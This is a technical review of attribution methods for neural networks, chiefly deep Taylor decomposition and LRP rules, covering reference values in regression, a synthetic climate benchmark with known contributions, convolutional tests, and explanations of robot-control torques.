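For bids of 1,100 and 900, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. Removing 1,000 from the output requires t = 100, which reduces the activations to 100, 100 and 0. The neuron for the sum of the bids then contributes 50 instead of 1,000, and the neuron for their difference 50 instead of 100. The z⁺-rule assigns 77.5 to the first bidder and 22.5 to the second. This is closer to the intended (100, 0) than the scaled values of 59 and 41, but the second bidder still gets almost a quarter of the gain.

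A second step makes the shifted neurons suitable for LRP by replacing each one with three ordinary ReLUs:

max(0, z) − x̃ = max(0, z − x̃) + max(0, −z) − max(0, x̃ − z)

The output is still exactly f(x) − ỹ, but two of the three copies reverse the sign of the original bias, so a network that met DTD's bias condition may no longer meet it. The proof that relevances are never negative doesn't carry over to the restructured network. Its output is also negative when the prediction is below ỹ.

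### Tests on small datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, few enough to compute Shapley values. They trained networks with 256 hidden neurons, explained them with the γ-rule, and measured the squared difference between the resulting attributions and clipped Shapley values. They divided this error by the error of random attributions with the correct total, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives the errors for a reference value halfway between the output for an all-zero input and the highest output.

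| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of eight inputs | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear function | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman (synthetic, nonlinear) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston house values | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all the datasets and reference values, restructuring gave an error over 22% lower than scaling did, and retraining gave one 17% lower. Subtracting an equal part of ỹ from every input's relevance did far worse, often worse than chance.

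The size of the improvement depends on treating clipped Shapley values as correct. In the linear example, (6, 4) would then count as an error because it differs from (5, 5), although it correctly describes the comparison with (8, 16). So would (0, 10), which is the right answer for a user who has the case (10, 10) in mind. The benchmark shows that restructuring approximates one reasonable convention better than scaling does, with less computation than Shapley values require.

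### Ages and molecular energies

In a larger demonstration, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network based on VGG-16 to predict age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. They restructured the network for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years, and used the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and the ε-rule in the layers above.

A 96-year-old's whole face had positive relevance with a reference age of 10, but with a reference of 80 the relevance was mainly around the eyes. A 50-year-old's face had no strongly positive or negative areas with a reference of 40. For a baby, the area around the hairline and hat became more important as the reference age rose, perhaps because the network confused the hat with white hair. Letzgus and colleagues didn't test this idea by removing the hat, and they showed only three faces.

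Letzgus and colleagues' other demonstration used SchNet, a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. They traced relevance along paths through the molecule and added it up for each atom and bond. Chemists expect most of the energy to be in the bonds, with more in double bonds than in single ones. With a reference of zero, the atoms received much of the relevance, and bonds of different strengths were hard to distinguish. They then retrained SchNet to predict energy relative to the mean energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds. In paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring now stood out. In a sample of 100 molecules, the atoms' share of the energy fell, though both the original and the retrained network assigned more energy to higher-order bonds.

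They also stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångström, which should make the molecule less stable. The retrained network's heatmap changed clearly around that bond, while the original network's heatmap hardly changed. But the predicted energy also fell by different amounts, 1.45 eV in the original network and 2.46 eV in the retrained one. Part of the difference between the heatmaps may therefore come from the retrained network's stronger response to the stretched bond. Restructuring would have avoided this ambiguity, because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

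### Combining DTD with integrated gradients

Two years earlier, Izzo (2019), in *Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models*, addressed a different weakness of DTD in regression. As the softplus example showed, a single first-order step can miss most of the output of a smooth, curved function. This is also true of tanh, which rises from −1 to 1.

Izzo keeps DTD's neuron-by-neuron decomposition but replaces the single step with many small ones, as in integrated gradients. The method still uses one step for linear and ReLU neurons, where one is enough. It then multiplies the contributions from successive layers to get each input's share of the output.

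The reference point for a curved neuron is the nearest permitted input at which its function reaches its lower bound. Finding this point is easy if the function only rises or only falls as each input increases. If the lower bound isn't zero, Izzo divides it among the inputs in proportion to their weights. Some functions approach their bound without reaching it, as tanh does with −1, so the search may only find an input where the function is close to its bound. Different neurons can need different reference points, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

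Izzo's regression example uses the American Housing Survey, with 51,808 homes and 162 features. The network has a tanh layer between two linear ones. A chart breaks down its predictions for 20 homes into contributions from six groups of features and, separately, from the biases. The breakdown is readable, but Izzo doesn't test whether the contributions are accurate.

The comparison with other methods is also only an argument. DeepLIFT lets the user supply one or more reference inputs, and Deep SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, suggests the average input. Izzo's method derives the reference from the model, which he presents as an advantage for researchers who have no particular baseline in mind. (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) notes that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero, so it too has a built-in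 reference.)

Taking the reference from the model removes an arbitrary choice, but such a reference can't be used to answer the question about 50 and 40, because nothing in the model singles out 40. For classification, Izzo does allow a user-defined level, where the reference point in the last hidden layer can be one whose output equals the decision threshold, but the housing example has no equivalent threshold.

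### Dividing the output into ranges

Retraining or restructuring a network prepares it for one reference value at a time. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) instead divides the output into ranges that can be explained separately and combined later. If the ranges are 10 units wide, an output of 50 consists of five parts of 10 each. To find out why the output is above 40, one explains only the part between 40 and 50.

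LRP would divide all five parts in the same proportions, because they all pass through the same output neuron. The method therefore trains a separate "range expert" for each part, on top of the network's existing hidden layers. This brings back some of the risks of retraining, since the experts may not use the same features as the original output.

In one test, a network predicted the ratings of Spanish red wines. Integrated gradients without the ranges identified price as by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. With the ranges, price mattered most in distinguishing excellent wines from poor ones. It hardly mattered in distinguishing excellent wines from good ones, where other features, such as the quality-related ones, mattered more. The network accounted for about 70% of the variation in ratings, so these results are a more reliable guide to its strategy than to what determines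 a wine's rating.

The test on faces, unlike the earlier study, checked the explanations by altering the images. For people with a predicted age above 77, ordinary LRP gave the mouth area positive relevance, while the explanation relative to 77 years gave it negative relevance. When the researchers replaced the mouth with that of an average, younger face, the predicted age rose in many cases, which supports the negative relevance. Replacing the eyes lowered the predicted age, which is consistent with both explanations.

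They also replaced inputs in order of relevance with values from examples near the reference value, and scored how closely the changes in output followed the attributions. Across five datasets, the ranges improved LRP's score by 2.5% to 50.7% and that of integrated gradients by 1.9% to 10.6%. But on a regression task made from handwritten digits, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of range, as LRP with nine range experts scored 0.78 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 1.32.

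### Baselines for real questions

The choice of baseline also matters for methods that let the user set it directly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a network that predicts the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures, an example from *Carefully choose the baseline*. Three baselines gave three different explanations:

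- Relative to 0 °C, the tropics and subtropics received most of the relevance, which reflects where the Earth is warm.
- Relative to the average for 1850–1880, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out as reasons why 2022 was warmer.
- Relative to a projected 2025, which was 0.3 °C warmer than 2022, the attributions were small and did not highlight the El Niño region of the Pacific.

All three explain the same prediction. A scientist studying climate change would probably want the second, and could draw the wrong conclusion from the first.

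When a method has no explicit baseline, this choice can be hidden in the data preparation. Gradient × input implicitly compares with an input of zero. Standardizing the data by subtracting each variable's average makes zero the average state. Higgs and colleagues note that this is often sensible in climate science, but the average may be a combination of values that never occurs. In DTD, the propagation rule sets a separate root for each neuron, so changing the rule can change the question being answered without the user noticing.

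*Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which attributes changes in business measures, recommends a single baseline when there is a natural one, such as the previous month. When any single choice would be noisy or arbitrary, it averages the attributions over many baselines from the data. For a linear model, this gives the same result as using the average input as the baseline. For a nonlinear model, the results can differ, and the advantage of averaging the attributions is that every comparison starts from a case that occurred.

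## Climate-style regression: comparing methods against a known answer

Most tests of attribution methods have no correct heatmap to compare against. Judging heatmaps by eye is subjective. Removing the highest-scoring inputs ranks the methods, but even the top-ranked one may have missed more important inputs. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, the correct explanation depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance for real data.

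The question-answering benchmark CLEVR-XAI partly solved this problem, because its designers knew which object should receive the relevance. They did not know how much relevance each pixel should get, or whether it should be positive or negative. The amount and sign both matter in regression, where inputs can raise or lower a prediction by measurable amounts.

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) presents a benchmark that provides both. It imitates the common climate science task of predicting a regional climate variable from a map of sea surface temperatures.

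### A target with known contributions

The target is a sum of functions, one for each point on the map:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

Each function C_i depends only on x_i, the temperature at grid point i, and is zero when x_i is zero. Point i therefore contributes exactly C_i(x_i) relative to a map of zeros.

The map has 458 grid points at a resolution of 10°. The inputs are temperature anomalies, or deviations from the seasonal normal, so zero means normal. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million random maps with the same correlations between grid points as in observed monthly temperatures. Neighbouring points therefore tend to be warm or cold together, as they do in the real ocean.

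Each C_i consists of straight segments that meet at five break points, one of which is always at zero. The slopes are random but similar at neighbouring points. For example, if the slope is 2 above zero and −1 below, warming by one unit from zero raises the target by 2, and cooling by one unit raises it by 1. Real climate responses can be lopsided too, since the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific (El Niño and La Niña) don't have equal and opposite effects elsewhere.

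The network had six hidden ReLU layers, shrinking from 512 neurons to 16, and a linear output. After training on 900,000 maps, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the target on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Mamalakis and colleagues released the data with the true contributions as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022).

The task breaks two of DTD's assumptions. The output can be negative, and so can the inputs, whereas the z⁺-rule requires inputs of zero or above. (DTD's rule for unrestricted inputs is the w²-rule.)

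The score is the correlation between a heatmap and the map of true contributions. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so a heatmap with relevances ten times too large would get the same score. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method conserves relevance.

### The scores

The table shows the correlations for one test map and the average correlations over all 100,000 test maps. For the single map, the true output was 0.066 and the network predicted 0.080. Smooth gradient averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and occlusion sets one input at a time to zero. LRP-0 is the ε-rule with ε set to zero.

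| Method | One map | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −0.08 | about 0 |
| Smooth gradient | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Gradient × input | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.82 | about 0.8 |
| LRP-0 | 0.82 | about 0.8 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.58, ignoring signs | below LRP-0 |
| DTD | 0.58, ignoring signs | – |

The gradient scores near zero because it measures the slope at each grid point, while the contribution is the slope times the anomaly. If a grid point has a slope of 2 and an anomaly of −1, its gradient is +2 but its contribution is −2. Anomalies are negative as often as positive, so matches and mismatches in sign cancel on average.

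DTD and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 (the α1β0-rule) gave similar heatmaps. Both made every relevance positive, even in the Atlantic, where the true contributions were negative. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore compared these two heatmaps with the absolute values of the true contributions. The score of 0.58 is lenient because this comparison ignores sign errors, but it is still below the 0.8 that other methods achieved with the signs included.

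On a second map, the true output was −0.147. DTD returned no heatmap because its derivation covers only positive outputs. The α1β0-rule gave every input zero or negative relevance. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP-0 again scored between 0.8 and 0.85.

### How a positive-only rule gets the sign wrong

Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −2 to an output of 1. If they feed the output neuron directly, the z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and assigns them relevances of 1 and 0. The heatmap correctly identifies the first input but doesn't show that the second lowered the output. It also understates the first input's effect, and would be the same if the contributions were +300 and −299.

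This explains why negative contributions are missing, but not why the Atlantic received positive relevance. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the α1β0-rule did not produce this error when applied to a linear model, and they suggest that such errors become more likely as models get more complex.

One hidden layer is enough to produce it. Suppose a network outputs h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₂). For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 4 and 3, so the output is 1. The network computes x₁ − 2x₂ for non-negative inputs, so the contributions are again +3 and −2.

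The z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to h₁ because h₂ has a negative weight. The rule then divides h₁'s relevance between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 1. The second input lowers the output by 3 through h₂ and raises it by 1 through h₁, but the rule has discarded h₂, so it counts only the positive effect.

| Rule | No hidden layer | One hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 in every layer | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
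| z⁺-rule in every layer | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| LRP-0 in the upper layer, z⁺-rule below | – | (3, −2) |

The test maps show the same problem. The α1β0-rule's heatmaps correlated more strongly with the absolute values of the contributions than with the positive contributions alone. If the rule had only left out negative contributions, the correlation with the positive contributions would have been higher.

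The problem is worse when the output is negative. If the contributions are +2 and −3, the output is −1, and the α1β0-rule divides this −1 in proportion to the positive contributions. The result is (−1, 0), which attributes the negative output entirely to the input that raised it. DTD returns no heatmap for negative outputs, which is safer.

### When the loss of sign matters

The loss is harmless if no input lowers the output much. It may also be acceptable if the user only wants to know what drove an unusually high value. Higgs and colleagues consider the α1β0-rule a natural choice for a network that converts satellite and lightning observations into radar reflectivity, a measure of how strongly rain and hail return a radar signal. The output is never negative, and forecasters care most about its extremes. But a non-negative output can still have negative contributions, so some of the highlighted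 inputs may have weakened the storm signal.

The loss misleads a scientist who wants to understand a mechanism. Suppose a warm Pacific adds 30 units to predicted rainfall and a warm Atlantic removes 29. The forecast is close to normal because two strong influences nearly cancel. A positive-only heatmap would distribute just one unit of relevance, and some of it might go to the Atlantic. The scientist could conclude that neither ocean mattered much, or that a warm Atlantic brings rain. Higgs and colleagues advise against using asymmetric rules such as α1β0 when the predicted quantity can be positive or negative.

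### Convolutional networks

The network in this benchmark was fully connected. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) repeats the comparison with a convolutional network on a classification task. Each 65 × 65 pixel image contained circular and square frames, and the network had to decide which kind covered more area. It classified just over 99% of the test images correctly.

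The correct answer again comes from a sum, in which each pixel in a square frame adds 1 and each pixel in a circular frame subtracts 1. The sign of the total determines the class. The table gives approximate correlations with the true contributions for two example images, this time with signs included.

| Method | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, α1β0-rule in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
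| The same, with a flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| DTD and the α1β0-rule in every layer | 0.1–0.2 |

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues report that the mixture in the first row also did best across many images, and the α1β0-rule did worst.

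DTD marked all the frames but mistakenly gave them all positive relevance. Losing the sign is enough to explain its low scores. In the first image, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, and a heatmap that gave every frame pixel the same positive relevance would have a correlation of 0.19. In the second image, the squares cover 255 pixels and the circle 342, and the correlation would be 0.14.

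A heatmap that marked only the pixels supporting the predicted class would also contain no negative relevance, but it would score 0.79 and 0.77. Most of the loss in score comes from presenting evidence against the prediction as evidence for it, rather than from leaving it out.

The mixture of rules avoids this as it does in the small network above. LRP-0 gives negative relevance to some neurons in the last convolutional layer, and the α1β0-rule preserves that sign through the layers below, down to the pixels.

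Gradient × input and integrated gradients also fell from joint first place to the middle of the ranking. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this partly to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of deeper networks resemble random noise.

The effect was stronger in the second task, which had no known answer. A network almost twice as deep classified climate simulations by the number of atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. In the example analysed, the heatmaps from gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP-0 were too noisy to interpret. DTD's heatmap was much clearer, with the most relevance on the winds around the two rivers that experts had marked. DTD can therefore be more useful than gradient methods for finding where in the input a deep network gets its information, but it doesn't reliably show whether an input raises or lowers the output. The network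 was only 62% accurate, so a clear heatmap for one correct prediction is limited evidence.

### Zero inputs and other baselines

Both benchmarks suit methods that treat zero as the reference. In the temperature data, an anomaly of zero contributes nothing by design, and in the images, empty pixels are zero and should receive no relevance.

Mamalakis and colleagues adapted the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues to see what happens when zero has a different meaning. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, a shift similar to converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius, and kept the predictions the same. The frame pixels were now zero, so gradient × input and most LRP rules, including α1β0, gave them no relevance. Integrated gradients failed in the same way because its baseline stayed at zero. The mixture with the flat rule was unaffected because a flat rule ignores input values.

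*Carefully choose the baseline*, the group's study of global temperature, limits how far the ranking applies. Relative to another reference map x̂, the true contributions in the temperature benchmark would be C_i(x_i) − C_i(x̂_i). The score would then compare a method whose baseline is fixed at zero with contributions measured from a different baseline. The study therefore recommends using the same baseline for every method in a comparison. It doesn't add to the ranking itself, because it compares only integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which gave almost identical results.

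### A benchmark with interacting inputs

Higgs and colleagues (2026) tested regression on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection and are known for their chaotic behaviour. The equations multiply variables together, so the inputs interact, unlike in the benchmarks above. A network with three hidden layers predicted the state of the system a short time ahead and explained 99.99% of the variance.

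When inputs interact, there is no single set of true contributions, so Higgs and colleagues calculated a separate reference for each family of methods. They derived the gradient from the physical equations, without using the network, and put it into each family's formula. For gradient × input and LRP, the reference is the input multiplied by this gradient.

The α1β0-rule was again the outlier. Its correlation with gradient × input was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for both the ε-rule and the γ-rule. When signs were ignored, its correlation fell to 0.50, while the other methods had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their matching references. For their heatmaps, Higgs and colleagues used the α1β0-rule only in the penultimate layer and the ε-rule elsewhere, so using it in one layer was enough to change the explanation.

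The comparison shows that the α1β0-rule measures something different from the other LRP rules. It doesn't prove that gradient × input is the right way to define a contribution, because its reference uses the same formula.

Two other recent benchmarks would probably not reveal the problem with signs. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) covers regression on bike rentals, house prices and wine quality, but it ranks the inputs by the size of their attributions and has no known contributions to compare them with. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calculates true attributions for synthetic data with three classes. In its linear dataset these are absolute values, so a method that reported every negative contribution as positive would not score any lower.

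### Did the network learn the same contributions?

The correct attributions for the target function may not be correct for the network trained on it. For a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients and occlusion both return C_i(x_i) exactly, so both should have scored 1 if the network had learned the temperature target perfectly. They scored about 0.8, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the network rather than the methods, even though its predictions were over 99% accurate.

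Correlated inputs make this possible. If two neighbouring points always have the same temperature, 2·x₁ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions, but the first gives all the credit to one point and the second divides it equally. The training data can't show which is right, so an attribution method that described the network correctly could still disagree with the target. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues study this effect in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, and Higgs and colleagues cite that paper's synthetic experiments as early evidence that the effect matters.

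A faithful method can therefore be expected to score roughly 0.8 on this benchmark, so DTD's result should be judged against 0.8 rather than 1. Scores for other models should also be judged against what a faithful method can reach on them. Gradient × input describes a linear model exactly, but it averaged only 0.55 when Mamalakis and colleagues applied it to the linear regression.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that importance scores taken from a data generator can disagree with the trained model. The Lorenz experiment shows that accurate forecasts don't rule this out, since the network's attributions agreed least with the physical references where its forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities.

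Additive targets also leave out the cases where methods disagree most. When inputs don't interact, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the same attributions. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output differently. A good score on an additive target doesn't show which division is better.

Specifying the model as well as the data is one way to remove the uncertainty about training. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic networks because a trained one may not rely on the intended features. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known, and derives the correct attributions relative to a stated baseline. Such a test can show whether a rule computes attributions of +3 and −2 correctly. However, a hand-built network may not reproduce the noisy gradients of a deep trained one, which were the main reason to prefer DTD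 in the atmospheric-river example.

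## Robot control: attributing negative torques

On the temperature benchmark, DTD returned no heatmap for a negative output. Robot controllers routinely produce negative outputs, because a motor torque (a turning force) is positive or negative depending on which way it turns the joint. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) changed the z⁺-rule to handle negative outputs, and used the result to estimate how much a robot relies on its camera versus its joint readings.

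The robot control networks receive a camera image and the arm's configuration, which includes the position and velocity of each joint. Convolutional layers reduce the image to feature points, which are locations in the image. Fully connected layers combine these points with the configuration and output one torque per joint. The last layer has no ReLU, so a torque can be positive or negative. Zero is a natural reference value because a motor with zero torque exerts no force. But the z⁺-rule applies only to non-negative inputs and outputs, and the torques and joint readings are centred on zero, so they can be negative.

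### Negative outputs

Suppose two hidden neurons with activations 1 and 2 feed a torque output through weights of 0.5 and −1. They contribute 0.5 and −2, so the torque is −1.5. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so it assigns −1.5 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, although the first neuron made the torque less negative.

The rule normally finds a root by lowering the inputs that have positive weights. Here, lowering the first activation to zero changes the torque to −2, which is further from zero. The formula instead gives the root (4, 2), where the first activation is higher. Expanding there attributes the negative torque to the first neuron because its activation is too small to cancel the second neuron's contribution. If both weights were negative, the rule would have no search direction and would divide by zero.

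Kim and Choi flip the sign of every weight that leads to a negative output, so the rule explains the torque's absolute value. With weights of −0.5 and 1, the output is 1.5, and lowering the second activation from 2 to 0.5 brings it to zero. The second neuron now receives 1.5 and the first receives nothing. In the formula, joints with a positive torque keep the ordinary z⁺-rule, while a joint j with a negative torque R_j passes neuron i the amount

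−[z_ij⁻ / Σ_i′ z_i′j⁻]·R_j, with z_ij⁻ = x_i·w_ij⁻

The flip also prevents relevances from cancelling when Kim and Choi sum them over all joints. Otherwise, a hidden neuron that receives a relevance of 2 from one joint and −2 from another would have a total of zero, even though it helps drive both joints.

However, taking the absolute value discards the torque's direction. For a single joint, one can restore the sign afterwards, but after adding up the torques of several joints, one can't tell from the heatmap in which direction a pixel influenced the elbow's torque. Explaining each joint separately would have avoided both the cancellation and the loss of direction.

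Methods that keep the signs of contributions don't need the flip. Gradient × input gives 0.5 and −2 in this example. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines Shapley values for continuous actions, which divide the average action among the features of the robot's situation. With a baseline of zero for both activations, Shapley values would also be 0.5 and −2.

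DTD still requires a bias of zero or less after the weights are flipped. For a negative output, the flip also reverses the sign of the bias, so the original bias must be zero or more. For a joint that turns both ways, a root is therefore guaranteed in both cases only if the bias is exactly zero.

### Negative inputs

The z⁺-rule treats every input with a positive weight as making a positive contribution, which is wrong when the reading is negative. Suppose a neuron receives readings of −2 and 3 through weights of −1 and 0.5. They contribute 2 and 1.5, and the neuron's activation and relevance are both 3.5. The z⁺-rule assigns nothing to the first reading, because its weight is negative, and all 3.5 to the second.

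Kim and Choi flip the sign of each negative input and of the weights attached to it, which leaves every product unchanged:

R_i = Σ_j [p_ij / Σ_i′ p_i′j]·R_j, with p_ij = x_i·w_ij⁺ if x_i > 0 and x_i·w_ij⁻ if x_i < 0

The published formula omits R_j, presumably by mistake. The two readings now receive 2 and 1.5. Since p_ij is the positive part of the contribution, this is the αβ-rule of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which already handled both positive and negative inputs.

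DTD's own w²- and z^B-rules also accept signed inputs. Unlike them, the changed z⁺-rule has the weakness we saw with shifted pixel values, so a joint's share depends on which position the engineers chose as zero.

### From joints to the end of the arm

The same torque may move a robot's hand a long way at the shoulder and only slightly at the wrist. Kim and Choi therefore weight the relevances from each joint by a factor

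α_j ∝ Δp_j / τ_j

where τ_j is the joint's torque and Δp_j is how far the end of the arm moves if that torque acts alone. They calculate the movement from a model of the arm's dynamics and geometry. Leaving biases aside, joint j distributes relevance equal to the size of its torque, so after weighting, its total is proportional to the distance it moves the end of the arm.

Suppose the shoulder and the wrist each exert a torque of 2. The shoulder's torque moves the hand 10 cm and the wrist's moves it 2 cm, so their factors are 5 and 1. If the shoulder's torque depends only on joint readings and the wrist's only on the image, the image receives 2 of 12 units, or 17%. With equal factors it would receive 50%. Kim and Choi set every factor to 1 if no model of the arm is available, so shares calculated without a model aren't comparable with shares calculated with one. The weighting also adds distances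 without regard to direction, so two joints that move the hand in opposite directions both count in full.

### Camera or joints?

Kim and Choi trained networks for three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and one on Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Each simulated task had four starting positions or targets. Baxter had to bring a block held in its right hand to its left hand, and it could locate the left hand only through the camera. The table gives the approximate share of relevance for each kind of input, averaged over the movement.

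| Task | Image | Configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target, simulated arm with 2 joints | 20% | 80% |
| Inserting a peg, simulated arm with 7 joints | 60% | 40% |
| Opening a door, simulated arm with 7 joints | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching the other hand, Baxter | 35% | 65% |

Within the configuration, positions received most of the relevance and velocities received little. In the simulated reaching task, where the configuration also included the position and velocity of the end of the arm, the image and the two kinds of position together received more than 90% of the relevance.

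In all four tasks, the image had a large share at the first step, which then fell steeply while the share of the joint positions rose. Kim and Choi explain this by the training method, guided policy search, which trains the network to imitate a few planned trajectories. At the start, the arm's position is similar for every trajectory, so only the image shows which one to follow. Later, the joint positions are enough to identify it. This explanation fits well with what happened when they moved the target during a movement. The image's share rose, and the share of the joint positions dropped suddenly, then recovered after several steps.

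They also conclude that velocity governs large movements and position governs fine ones, because the velocity share fell as the arm approached its target. This is less convincing, because under the changed z⁺-rule a reading's relevance shrinks with the reading itself. An arm that slows down near its target has velocities close to zero, so their share can fall even if the network treats velocity the same way throughout.

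The heatmaps were harder to interpret. In the peg task, a point on the desk received high relevance, and in the door task, points that looked irrelevant received more relevance than the rest. The robots still succeeded, so Kim and Choi infer that a robot can complete a task without looking at the relevant parts of the image. The heatmaps may instead have been wrong. Covering or moving those points and checking whether the torques changed could have distinguished the two explanations, but the study doesn't include such a test.

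### Does agreement between methods show that they are right?

Kim and Choi acknowledge that no ground truth exists for these relevances. To check their results, they repeated the analysis with guided backpropagation and Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP). They multiplied the guided gradients by the inputs so that all three methods would take the size of the input into account. They report consistent tendencies across the methods, with slight differences for the peg task. However, their charts show all three methods only for the door task.

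Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, designed RAP to rank neurons by how much they influence the output, whichever way they push it. The method has three steps:

1. In the last hidden layer, it takes the absolute value of each neuron's contribution and rescales the results to add up to the output.
2. In each layer below, it passes a neuron's relevance down through the positive contributions, and an additional amount through the negative ones.
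3. It removes the excess by subtracting the same amount from every active neuron, which makes the least influential ones negative.

Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3, 0.1 and −1 from three active neurons. The z⁺-rule assigns them relevances of 0.97, 0.03 and 0, while RAP assigns 0.89, −0.05 and 0.16. RAP gives the small positive contribution negative relevance and the negative contribution positive relevance, so negative relevance in RAP means that a neuron is unimportant rather than that it lowers the output.

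Nam and colleagues tested RAP on image classifiers, where its positive relevance matched the outlines of objects better than the α1β0-rule's did. On ImageNet, the average overlap was 62% for RAP and 56% for the α1β0-rule. This test measures how well a method finds the object, so it doesn't show whether the method divides a torque correctly.

The next table shows the methods applied to the torque of −1.5. RAP and guided backpropagation start from the flipped weights, and the row for RAP shows its first step.

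| Method | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution to the torque | 0.5 | −2 |
| Plain z⁺-rule | −1.5 | 0 |
| Changed z⁺-rule | 0 | 1.5 |
| RAP | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Guided backpropagation × input | 0 | 2 |

The changed z⁺-rule and guided backpropagation both give all the attribution to the second neuron. They agree because, for a single output and non-negative activations, guided backpropagation times the input equals x_i·w_ij⁺, the numerator of the z⁺-rule. The two methods therefore always divide a single torque among the last hidden neurons in the same proportions. They can differ in lower layers, but both still discard negative signals. None of the three methods shows that the first neuron opposed the movement.

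Their agreement is weak evidence, because methods that share a limitation can agree and all be wrong. In the image classifiers discussed earlier, the z⁺-rule and guided backpropagation also produced heatmaps that barely depended on the chosen output. A method that keeps negative contributions, such as integrated gradients, would have been a more independent check.

For self-driving cars, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, highlighted the parts of a road image that affected a network's steering. Their method averages the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average and multiplies it by the one below, and repeats this down to the image. It never uses the steering angle or the fully connected layers that calculate it, so its maps would stay the same if someone changed those layers to make the car turn left instead of right. Bojarski and colleagues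 found these maps very similar to LRP's. Both methods may well find the visible features the network responds to, but the similarity can't show that either explains the angle.

### Changing the input and watching the behaviour

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, tested such maps by shifting the highlighted regions sideways in 200 road images and measuring the change in steering. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. They had widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, so the test supports the maps' general location more than their fine detail. A similar test could have settled whether the point on the desk influenced the robot.

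*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of this kind for the α1β0-rule, with the w²-rule in the first layer. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall did not measurably affect any of the agents.

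Gradients, smoothed gradients and a perturbation method also identified the first group's reliance on the bricks, so this result isn't evidence for the α1β0-rule over the other methods. But the methods gave different absolute amounts. In a version of Pong, the other three put more than 60% of their relevance on the background, while LRP put more on the balls, paddles and scores. This is a reason to treat a figure such as 20% for the camera as specific to the method, and to rely more on comparisons between robots or between moments.

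The output can also be ambiguous. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that agents such as DQN output a value for each action that combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A heatmap for this value may show why the agent expects a high score rather than why it moves left. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged attributions by how well the agent's actions could be reconstructed from them, and found perturbation-based methods significantly better suited to this than the alternatives.

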